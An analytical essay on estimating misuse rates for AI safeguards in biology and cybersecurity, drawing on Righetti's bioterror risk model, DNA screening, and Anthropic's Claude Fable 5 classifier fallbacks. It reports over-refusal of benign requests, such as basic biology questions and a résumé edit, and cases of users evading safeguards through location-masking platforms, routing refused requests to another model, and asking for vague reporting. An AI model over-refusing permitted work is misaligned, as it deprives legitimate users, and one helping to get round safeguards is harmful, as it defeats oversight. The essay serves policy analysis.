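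Righetti's own count is wider and starts with everyone who has a doctorate in "wet lab" biology, which involves experiments on biological material rather than computer work. He gave older graduates less weight because their skills may be out of date, and left out people who couldn't afford to equip a small laboratory. He calculated a total of about 100,000 people worldwide, then raised it to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. One of these, by a biosecurity consulting firm, used data such as the number of journal articles from different countries.

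Counting the people named on virus and vaccine papers is a useful check but would be a poor main method. Statisticians and doctors who never handle a virus appear as authors, while people who develop vaccines for companies may publish little.

The United States also has an official list of people approved to work with pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work, had 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people approved for access. The list includes people who work on foot-and-mouth disease, the toxin ricin or a bacterium that makes plants wilt, so many of them may never have worked on a human virus. It also omits many vaccine researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* says that the programme covers only certain agents,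 and that no other overarching federal law with enforceable penalties governs laboratory safety and security.

This list only partly overlaps with the staff of high-containment laboratories, which have extra barriers to keep pathogens in. The two groups differ because approval is based on the organism, while the containment level depends on how much protection the work requires.

| Group | Approximate number | Capability it matches |
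|---|---|---|
| Virologists with doctorates, worldwide | 9,000 | Expert help with modifying particular viruses |
| People approved for select agents, US | 8,902 | Help with the listed pathogens and toxins |
| People with skills similar to a virologist's, worldwide | 35,000 | Help with constructing a known virus |
| Wet-lab biology doctorates, worldwide | 150,000 | Help with laboratory methods and failed experiments |
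| Science and engineering graduates with enough money, worldwide | 20 million | General explanations of biology |

The legitimate group shrinks as the capability becomes more hazardous. Any of the 150,000 might ask why an experiment failed, and so might their students. Only some of the 9,000 have a legitimate use for help with making a virus spread more easily. Attackers are probably interested in both, so a company that uses the 150,000 to defend answering the second request overstates the legitimate share of demand.

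Published estimates of how many people could build a virus from synthetic DNA measure something different. Righetti's central estimate is 89,000 potential attackers, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000, and nearly all of them will never attack anyone. The estimate includes graduates with no professional reason to build a virus, and it leaves out honest researchers who lack the skill and might want an AI's help for that reason.

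### The record of attacks and attempts

Biological terrorism has killed very few people, and no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic. Righetti cites a review of attacks from 1970 to 2019 that found nine deaths, five of them from the anthrax letters of 2001. Most of the attacks involved anthrax, salmonella or ricin. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons, including anthrax, before it turned to the nerve gas sarin.

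The number of attempts depends on what counts as an attempt. A history of the twentieth century cited by Righetti found 14 cases of terrorists interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired one. A database of attempts by non-state groups and individuals to obtain unconventional weapons has 130 biological cases, of which 26 succeeded. Forty-eight of the 130 involved individuals, and ten of those succeeded. Few of these people were trying to cause an epidemic. Righetti concluded that in 30 years there had been about two science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they had been able to make one.

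Public records probably miss many attempts. They contain about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years. Some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin, which is at least thirty times the recorded rate. Police may not publicise a plot they have stopped, and someone who gives up after a month leaves little trace. Successful attempts are also easier to notice than failed ones, so the recorded success rate is likely to be too high.

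### From capable people to expected deaths

Righetti's report for the research non-profit GovAI tries to use tests of AI models' capabilities to estimate how many people would die. It covers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. It is also limited to engineered viruses that cause an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

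The model multiplies six quantities. The first is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. The second is the share of them who could build a known virus in a working laboratory, and the third is the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The fourth is the share who would try in a given year, which means putting in at least a month of effort. The last two are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic and the number of deaths if it does.

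These are the central values without the AI capabilities he is concerned about:

| Step | Wet-lab biology doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could build a virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
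| Attacks per year | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.0007 |

The last row is the product of the others, about 0.009 attacks a year, or roughly one in 115 years. Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation treats it as the share who succeed. He gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic and, from his simulations, he estimates the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

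People with doctorates account for about 70% of the attacks in this table, although they make up less than 0.1% of the population it covers. The main group of legitimate users is therefore also the main source of risk before AI has any effect. People with doctorates are more likely to succeed, and Righetti assumes that they are also more likely to try, partly because they know an attack is possible. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, was an anthrax researcher.

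Righetti estimates the death toll from the history of natural epidemics at 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. The overall estimate is about 2,000 expected deaths a year, with a range from 146 to 35,000. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750. The published 2,000 is lower because it is the median of many simulated runs, and a median gives little weight to the few runs with enormous death tolls. The break-even formula requires an average, so the published figure probably understates the harm.

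Righetti then supposes that AI reaches two thresholds. In the first, a controlled trial finds that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores at seven out of nine. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

The time limit matters because most would-be attackers give up. Righetti estimates that of those who work at it for a month, 32% continue for three months and 8% for a year. But nearly two thirds of the successes that experts expect from graduates today come from people who keep going for at least a year. An AI that helped only those few would add little to the risk. To add much more, it would have to help people succeed who would otherwise quit after a few months.

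If AI crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the number of people able to build a virus and overcome the obstacles would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual risk of an epidemic would rise to about 1% and expected deaths to 14,000. At $8.75 million per life, the extra 12,000 deaths would cost about $100 billion a year. Righetti also assumes that a better chance of success would double the share of graduates who try. Using the central values, people with doctorates would then account for less than a fifth of attacks, and science graduates for more than 60%.

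Six biosecurity experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their combined median for the annual risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's result. But they had already read a draft of his reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. They also disagreed with one another, and for some quantities their 90% ranges did not overlap. The experts' median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase about a sixth the size of his.

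The 1% success rate for graduates is particularly contested. Some experts Righetti interviewed thought that even someone with a doctorate would struggle outside their specialism, while others thought that most novices could learn from online courses. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot learn from written instructions. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can manage difficult laboratory work, but one success is weak evidence of how many others would fail, and chemistry may be a poor guide to growing viruses.

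### A misuse rate for people, not for capable people

An AI company would also receive requests from would-be attackers who had no chance of succeeding. If Righetti's rates apply to everyone in each group, and not only to those with the skill, about 2.6 people a year worldwide would try to make an epidemic virus. Two of them would be from the least qualified group. Dividing by different legitimate communities gives these misuse rates:

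| Legitimate users | 2.6 attackers a year | 80 attackers a year |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 with virology skills | 76 per million | 2,300 per million |
| 150,000 with wet-lab doctorates | 18 per million | 530 per million |
| 20 million science graduates | 0.13 per million | 4 per million |

The second column of rates multiplies the number of attackers by thirty, the factor by which the experts thought public records undercount people with an interest in ricin. Even then, at least 99.7% of users are legitimate in every row. But the highest rate in the table is more than 17,000 times the lowest, mostly because of the choice of community.

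If a company served only people with doctorates and could verify them perfectly, the misuse rate would be Righetti's 0.3 per million instead of 18. Expected harm would fall by much less than this sixtyfold drop, because the excluded attackers, those without doctorates, were the least likely to succeed.

### What DNA orders can reveal

An order for synthetic DNA is better evidence of a real project than a request to a chatbot, because it shows that someone is ready to spend money on material, not just that they want information. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. If there is a match, staff can check who the customer is and what the DNA is for.

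A match shows what the customer ordered but not why. Vaccine developers, makers of diagnostic tests and university virologists all need DNA from dangerous organisms. Suppose each of the 8,902 people approved under the American programme placed one matching order a year, all 2.6 of the world's would-be attackers ordered from the same companies, and screening caught every one. Legitimate customers would account for about 3,400 of every 3,401 flagged orders. The true ratio could easily be higher, because a busy laboratory orders far more than once a year and many would-be attackers give up before they order anything.

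We can therefore learn little about attackers from the share of orders that a company flags. That share depends mainly on who the customers are and how broadly the company defines a match. A supplier to virology institutes could flag many times more orders than a supplier to plant breeders without facing any more danger. If a company shortened its list of dangerous sequences, its flag rate would fall even though demand had not changed.

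The outcome of the follow-up would be more informative, but people can fail a check for reasons other than planning an attack. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program, which uses FBI checks, granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, or about one for every 234 approvals. The most common reason, which applied to seven of the 18, was being in the United States unlawfully, so counting all 18 as would-be attackers would be a serious mistake. A DNA company would make the same mistake if it counted every customer it turned away for having no institution or failing to answer its questions.

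Passing a check is also weak evidence of innocence. The FBI searches electronic records, which would reveal a past conviction but not a plan to cause harm. A researcher who intends harm can truthfully name their employer and give a plausible purpose, which is one reason Righetti thinks people with doctorates have a better chance of overcoming practical obstacles.

Screening also misses some orders, and no count includes attackers who avoid the companies that screen. When Righetti wrote, government guidelines on screening were not legally binding, and companies' practices varied. In a survey he used, the median expert thought that about 10% of science graduates could obtain the DNA for a dangerous influenza virus if screening stayed voluntary. Some experts gave much higher figures and cited private tests of the system.

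If DNA companies published how many customers they flagged, cleared and refused, an AI company could compare the number of people who ask about a pathogen with the number who go on to order its DNA.

### The scientists Anthropic banned

Five cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 do not fit the division between researchers and attackers used in the counts so far. All five involved working scientists who had used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. Most of the scientists had ties to state institutions or state-funded programmes. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

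The first case began in May 2026, when a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to do gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, and theirs concerned how well the virus spreads and how it evades immunity. Anthropic accepts that similar work could lead to better vaccines and treatments. It investigated further because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military research institute.

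The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, at civilian and military institutions. The platform disguised its users' location and used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned within days. The chikungunya research also went ahead, and Claude later helped edit documents describing its results. The documents emphasised that the changes made the virus lose functions. This could be a way of disguising the work, but vaccine researchers weakening a virus would describe it the same way.

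In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave limited, mostly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted the entire orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two researchers redesigned venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. One told Claude to keep the identity of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports to a national research programme.

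People disagree about how strongly these cases point to weapons development. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Hiding one's location is weak evidence, because any scientist in a blocked region has to do it to use Claude, whatever the research is for. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes a stronger claim from Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report in advance. Weber went further than the evidence when he called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI.

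Scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers on a weapons programme, and Anthropic notes that most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. An interviewer would have found these researchers honest, with a good reason for every question they asked. A count that classifies individuals by their intentions would therefore put nearly everyone in such a programme on the legitimate side, even though the people running it intended harm.

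Classifying people by their employer creates the opposite error. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If two of the 35 served a weapons programme, the misuse rate would be about 6%, hundreds of thousands of times Righetti's rate for individuals with doctorates, but banning all 35 would stop 33 legitimate projects. Anthropic hasn't said how many it considers dangerous, and it may not be able to tell.

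We can't settle these cases with Righetti's model because it leaves out states. He chose lone wolves partly because they are the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. A state laboratory already has trained staff, equipment and pathogens, and an AI that drafts a grant application in an hour may save its scientists time without letting them do anything new. In that case, the uplift per request is small. But a state programme can make thousands of requests over several years, and it is much more likely than a lone graduate to complete a project.

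Anthropic called its five cases notable rather than typical, so their number is not an estimate of how many such projects exist. But the cases show that researchers counted as legitimate can also be people a government might worry about.

### The GovAI figures in the break-even formula

The break-even misuse rate is approximately the benefit to a legitimate user divided by *qH*, the expected harm from a malicious one. Righetti's figures give *q* and *H* for science graduates if AI crosses his two thresholds. The model adds ten percentage points to their chance of building a virus, 33% of those who can build one overcome the practical obstacles, and 20% of releases become epidemics. Multiplying these gives a *q* of 0.66%, or about 1 in 150. At 2.5 million deaths and $8.75 million per life, *H* is about $22 trillion. Each malicious graduate with access to the model therefore adds about $144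 billion of expected harm.

Righetti estimates harm but not benefit, so *b* is an assumption. If the help is worth $10,000 a year to each honest graduate, the break-even misuse rate is 0.07 per million, or about one in 14 million. He estimates that 0.06 per million graduates would attempt an attack once AI makes success more likely. On these numbers, the benefit is slightly larger than the harm, but the margin is far too small to rely on.

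The calculation also assumes that all 20 million graduates would benefit. If only one in a hundred had any use for laboratory help, there would be 200,000 honest users and the same number of attackers. Demand would still be 99.9994% legitimate, but the misuse rate would be 6 per million, nearly ninety times the break-even rate.

The result is less favourable for people with doctorates than their credentials suggest. Righetti assumes that AI would double their laboratory success rate to 40%, which makes *q* 2.7% and the expected harm from each malicious user nearly $590 billion. At 0.3 attackers per million, AI's help would have to be worth about $176,000 a year to each honest researcher to offset the harm. Few would save time worth that much. But their combined work would also offset the harm if it lowered the annual chance of an equally deadly natural epidemic by 0.12 percentage points.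 If such epidemics began in 2% of years, researchers would have to prevent about one in seventeen, which is demanding but not absurd for the world's vaccine and virus laboratories.

Changing one input at a time for the graduates, over Righetti's 90% ranges, shows which of them matter most:

| Input | Range | Break-even misuse rate, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of overcoming practical obstacles | 10% to 70% | 0.23 to 0.03 |
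| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 0.14 to 0.03 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 1.7 to 0.02 |

The number of deaths has by far the largest effect on the break-even rate, which changes a hundredfold between the lowest and highest death estimates. The share of people who would try an attack doesn't affect the break-even rate, because that share is the misuse rate a company has to compare with the break-even rate. Righetti's range for the share, before AI raises it, also spans a factor of a hundred, from 0.003 to 0.3 per million. The company's decision therefore depends mostly on these two inputs.

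Centuries of natural epidemics give some guide to the number of deaths, but estimates of the share of people who would try an attack rest on a handful of cases and a good deal of judgment. Righetti thinks government agencies with private information have the best chance of narrowing the estimate. The share may also change as AI improves, because people are more likely to attempt something they think will work. In his model, raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share who try to one per million alone leaves them below 33,000. If both happen, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

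## How Claude Fable 5 blocked cybersecurity and biology requests

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run important infrastructure. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards that routed most questions on hazardous subjects to an older, weaker model. Anthropic has since published several figures on how often these safeguards activate. The figures measure how much demand the company blocked, but readers can easily mistake them for a measure of misuse.

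### The classifiers and the safety margin

Classifiers check each conversation with Fable 5. When one detects a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the request goes to a fallback model instead (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user gets a notice about the switch. The classifiers also look for distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable's answers. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes the notice, which warned that the safeguards "may flag safe, normal content as well".

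Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version that followed in September, describes how the cybersecurity classifier works. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which examines the conversation. The system combines the results from both to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges and gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because those would let attackers work at scale.

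Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 (innocent) to 100 (harmful), its scores can be off by 15 points in either direction, and the company wants to stop every request that deserves a 60 or more. It then has to block every request that scores 45 or more, including some that deserve only a 30. A wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more innocent ones. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than that of any earlier model.

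### Four categories of cybersecurity work

After the launch, Anthropic published a list of cybersecurity tasks in four categories, with the treatment it intended for each:

| Category | Two examples | Treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system through its computers | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
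| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; searching logs for signs of a break-in | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic categorises tasks by judging whether attackers or defenders gain more from them. It admits that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, which red teams practise. It prohibits them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks.

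In terms of the break-even formula, Anthropic is comparing *qH*, the expected harm from a malicious request, with *b*, the benefit of a legitimate one. That is enough to rank tasks by hazard. Deciding where in the ranking to start blocking also requires the misuse rate, but Anthropic published no figures with the list on how much of the use in each category was defensive. The closest it came was to describe low-risk dual use as activities where usage tends towards defence, which could mean 51% defensive use or 99.9%.

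The categories also affect what Anthropic counts as a false positive. A penetration tester with a client's written permission is a legitimate user by ordinary standards. But Anthropic means to block penetration testing for everyone who uses Fable 5, so it would count blocking this tester as correct. Its false positive rate can therefore be much lower than the share of blocked users who had a good reason to ask.

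Anthropic judges the risk of requests to find software flaws by uplift, or how much the model adds to what people can already do. It treats a flaw that other widely available models could find as low risk, and one that only top experts could normally find as high risk. A competitor's new model could therefore move a request into a lower risk category, even though the same people were asking for the same reasons.

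Anthropic lists reverse engineering malware and responding to incidents as benign, so it would regard a refusal to unscramble malware as a mistake. This partly addresses Bianco's complaint about models that refuse defenders during an attack. But a defender who wants a working exploit to test their own company's systems would still get the fallback.

### Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions

At launch, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, based on early data. This figure covers every kind of fallback, but the Executive Brief's headline, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, presents it as an admission about blocked greetings.

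A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests that Anthropic blocked could be far below 5%. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain 40 requests each and 50 of the sessions include a fallback. If Anthropic blocked one request in each of those 50 sessions, it would have blocked 50 of 40,000 requests, or about 0.1%. If it blocked half of the requests in those sessions, the share would be 2.5%.

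Longer sessions also have more chances to trigger a classifier. If every request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fallback, a session of 40 requests has about a 4% chance of at least one, and a session of 400 has a 33% chance. A programmer who works with the model all day could see fallbacks often without asking about anything unusual.

An average over all users also hides large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results from two AI testing firms. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both firms were measuring the model's ability, so none of their questions were attempts at misuse.

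The misuse rate among real users was presumably above zero, but it can't be worked out from the 5% figure. The classifiers respond mainly to the subject of a request, so they could have triggered in 5% of sessions even if nobody had harmful aims. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught every such session, malicious sessions would make up one in 500 of the sessions with a fallback.

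The figure could also fall without any change in the classifiers. A biologist who expects to end up with Opus may choose it from the start, which would remove their questions from Fable 5's statistics. This effect would be small in Anthropic's early data but could be larger in later figures.

### Complaints from users

The News International published *Why Anthropic's Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) the day after the launch. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that security researchers similarly complained that simple tasks such as analysing code set off the filters, and that some critics considered this a reason not to use the model at all.

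The Executive Brief lists bug reports from users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One user couldn't get help editing a résumé for a job as an application security architect. Anthropic's older classifiers had also wrongly blocked requests involving résumés. Another user asked Anthropic to allow work on laboratory management software that had nothing to do with research.

These reports are good evidence of what kinds of harmless requests Fable 5 blocked, but poor evidence of how many it blocked, because people who are annoyed and have nothing to hide are the most likely to file a bug report. Someone who wanted help with an attack would be unlikely to complain in public.

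Users also can't complain about an intervention they don't notice. At launch, Anthropic hid one set of safeguards, which limited help with developing advanced AI models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, while it could target hidden ones more narrowly and expected very few false positives. Anthropic soon decided this was the wrong trade-off and made the interventions visible. If they had stayed hidden, outsiders would have had little chance of checking whether there really were few false positives.

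The cybersecurity blocks first became stricter and later looser. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic warned would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Three days later, a Russian news report, *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* (Antipov, 2026), described programmers running into this problem.

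The case for the new classifier is weak if it is judged by the uplift it prevents. Anthropic had found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in Amazon's report. On that evidence, an attacker would have gained almost nothing from Fable 5's answers, so *q* was close to zero and blocking them prevented little harm. The classifier also interrupted programmers more often, though it may have helped to get the export controls lifted.

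### The 85% fall in biology fallbacks

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August, it announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). For the update, the company rewrote the rules that define allowed and blocked content, describing harmless uses in detail, and consulted internal and external experts. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier.

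Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and expected doctors to get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which by then was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

If the test reflected what people normally ask, about 850 of every 1,000 earlier biology fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic now considers safe enough to answer. Along with any attempts at misuse, the other 150 would include questions from working virologists and toxicologists and harmless requests that still fell within the safety margin.

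In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same 85% more narrowly, as the drop in how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 earlier fallbacks involved such requests. An 85% drop in those alone would remove 510 fallbacks, so the total would fall by only 51%. On this reading, we can't use the 85% to work out what share of all the blocked requests was benign, because it counts only benign ones.

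A fall in fallbacks also does not by itself show that a classifier has become more accurate. A company could get the same fall by raising the threshold for blocking, which would let more of the dangerous requests through. Anthropic did check that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Comparing the benefit with the risk would require the detection rates before and after the update.

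### The 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September with looser cybersecurity safeguards. It described the result as both 60% fewer false positives and about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. The two reductions would be equal only if every intervention were a false positive, or if false positives and correct blocks had fallen at the same rate.

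Part of the fall came from a change in the rules. Anthropic now let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. An invented example shows how this affects the count. Suppose the old safeguards intervened 100 times and the new ones receive exactly the same requests:

| Request | Old interventions | New interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding and debugging | 30 | 10 |
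| Looking for flaws in source code | 40 | 0 |
| Penetration testing and exploit development | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

Interventions fall by 60%. Of every 100 interventions under the old rules, better recognition of ordinary coding removes 20, and permission to look for flaws removes 40. If the old rules prohibited all 40 of those searches for flaws, 30% of the old interventions were false positives under the old rules, and 70% of the same interventions would be under the new ones. The legitimate share of blocked demand more than doubles because Anthropic changed its mind about one task, without any change in users' behaviour or intentions.

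The baseline may also have made the fall look larger. Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which could mean the stricter ones it introduced in July. If, for example, those had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% fall would leave 60, which is 40% below the level at launch.

Anthropic explains in its *System Card* that defenders can usually read the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled program, the version that runs on a computer and is much harder for people to read. Fable 5.1 therefore searches source code for flaws but not compiled programs. The new rule separates the two groups only roughly, because some people, as Anthropic accepts, have innocent reasons to search compiled programs, and attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can.

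Anthropic's capability tests are better evidence for the rule. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Opus 5 was already available and allowed to search source code, so Fable 5.1 would give attackers little extra help in finding flaws. But Mythos 5.1 was better at developing exploits. It produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts against a version of the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, compared with 131 for Opus 5. It therefore makes sense to block exploit development while allowing searches for flaws, even if the same people want both.

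To test the revised safeguards, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model judge whether each session was purely defensive. It then measured how many of the defensive ones each model's classifiers would have blocked. Fable 5.1's classifiers would have blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though more than Opus 5's. Anthropic had widened the safety margin again because Fable 5.1 was more capable, but the classifiers still produced fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

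Anthropic published these block rates but not the share of sampled sessions that were purely defensive. That share would have measured legitimate demand more closely than anything it did release about Fable. It would still have been imperfect, because the language model classified the type of work, not the user's purpose. It could have labelled an authorised penetration test as offensive and an attacker's routine debugging as defensive.

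### Anthropic's case for blocking broadly

Anthropic's main reply to the complaints is that broad blocks let it release the model earlier. It wrote in August that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The improved classifier arrived 59 days after launch, which is consistent with that claim. Mowshowitz similarly argues that users who dislike getting Opus in 5% of sessions would otherwise have had Opus in all of them.

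This argument works well for lawyers and web developers, who got a better model two months sooner. The early release made little difference to virologists, who got Opus for professional questions either way. The argument also doesn't establish how wide the margin should have been, because Anthropic might have been able to release the model just as early with fewer subjects blocked.

The fallback also makes a false positive less harmful to the user than an outright refusal. The user loses the difference in quality between Fable's answer and Opus's, which may be tiny for a question about symptoms. Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of the average loss. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable scored 55.8%.

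Fable 5.2, the current version, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and that organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6% on a test of scientific computing, and attributes the gap to the safeguards. The gap could also be due to chance, since the standard error on the same test in September was about four percentage points. The test doesn't measure how much the safeguards hinder a virologist whose main work triggers the classifiers every day.

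Anthropic's other reply is that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It points to a test in which Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes to an adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies, would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Without special training for the task, Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models built for work on proteins. Anthropic warns that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

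The fallback can strengthen this argument. Righetti's figures for science graduates gave a break-even misuse rate of 0.07 per million if the model's help was worth $10,000 a year to each honest graduate. If Opus provides 80% of that benefit and none of the added danger, blocking Fable costs each honest graduate only $2,000 a year, and the break-even rate falls to about 0.014 per million. Righetti's estimate of 0.06 malicious graduates per million is slightly below the first rate but more than four times the second. A good fallback therefore turns a nearly balanced decision into a fairly clear case for blocking. The case is weaker if Opus also helps attackers.

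That calculation applies to help with building a virus. Answering a school biology question adds practically nothing to an attacker's chance of success, so the size of the catastrophe can't justify blocking it. The only justification is that the classifier couldn't yet distinguish such questions from dangerous ones reliably enough, and that mostly stopped being a good reason once Anthropic had a better classifier.

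### Figures that would reveal a misuse rate

Anthropic could calculate a misuse rate from its fallbacks if it knew how many of them involved malicious users and how many malicious users the classifiers missed:

Misuse rate = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions that are malicious / share of malicious sessions that are flagged

If the classifiers flag 5% of sessions and catch 90% of malicious ones, the result depends entirely on the middle term:

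| Flagged sessions that are malicious | Misuse rate per million sessions |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5,556 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 |

We can't tell from the published figures which row is closest to the truth. The top row is unlikely because detectors have low precision when misuse is rare, but the remaining rows still span a very wide range.

To narrow the estimate, people would have to review a random sample of flagged sessions and, as with any chatbot log, a much larger sample of sessions the classifiers allowed. The recall figures in the *System Card* can't replace that second sample. They show that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test, but Anthropic counted high-risk dual-use examples as harmful. Blocking a penetration test therefore counts as a success whether the person asking is a criminal or a member of a bank's own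 security team.

Anthropic would have to report the results separately for cybersecurity and biology, because a combined rate could hide a rare but catastrophic risk among many minor ones. It would also need to publish the total number of sessions, requests and accounts in each field, since 5% of all sessions could be half of the biology sessions or nearly all of them. Each figure should refer to one version of the safeguards, because the rules for both fields changed within three months of launch.

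Anthropic has had much of the data needed for such a count. When it launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic on models of this class, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to identify false positives. It has since made exceptions for some business customers and is introducing a system that stores their data on infrastructure they control. Under that system, customers will by default do any human review themselves, so Anthropic would need their findings to include their traffic in a misuse rate.

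## Programmes that verify users before giving access

Anthropic blocked penetration testing in Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't yet limit it to people it trusted. Verified access is a way to do that. The company checks a user's identity, employer or purpose, then unlocks the capability for that user. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such programmes for cybersecurity, and Anthropic also has one for the life sciences. Better filters alone weren't enough. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it knew of no AI developer whose safeguards were robust enough to prevent misuse of its strongest model's cyber capabilities.

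### Sorting applicants into groups

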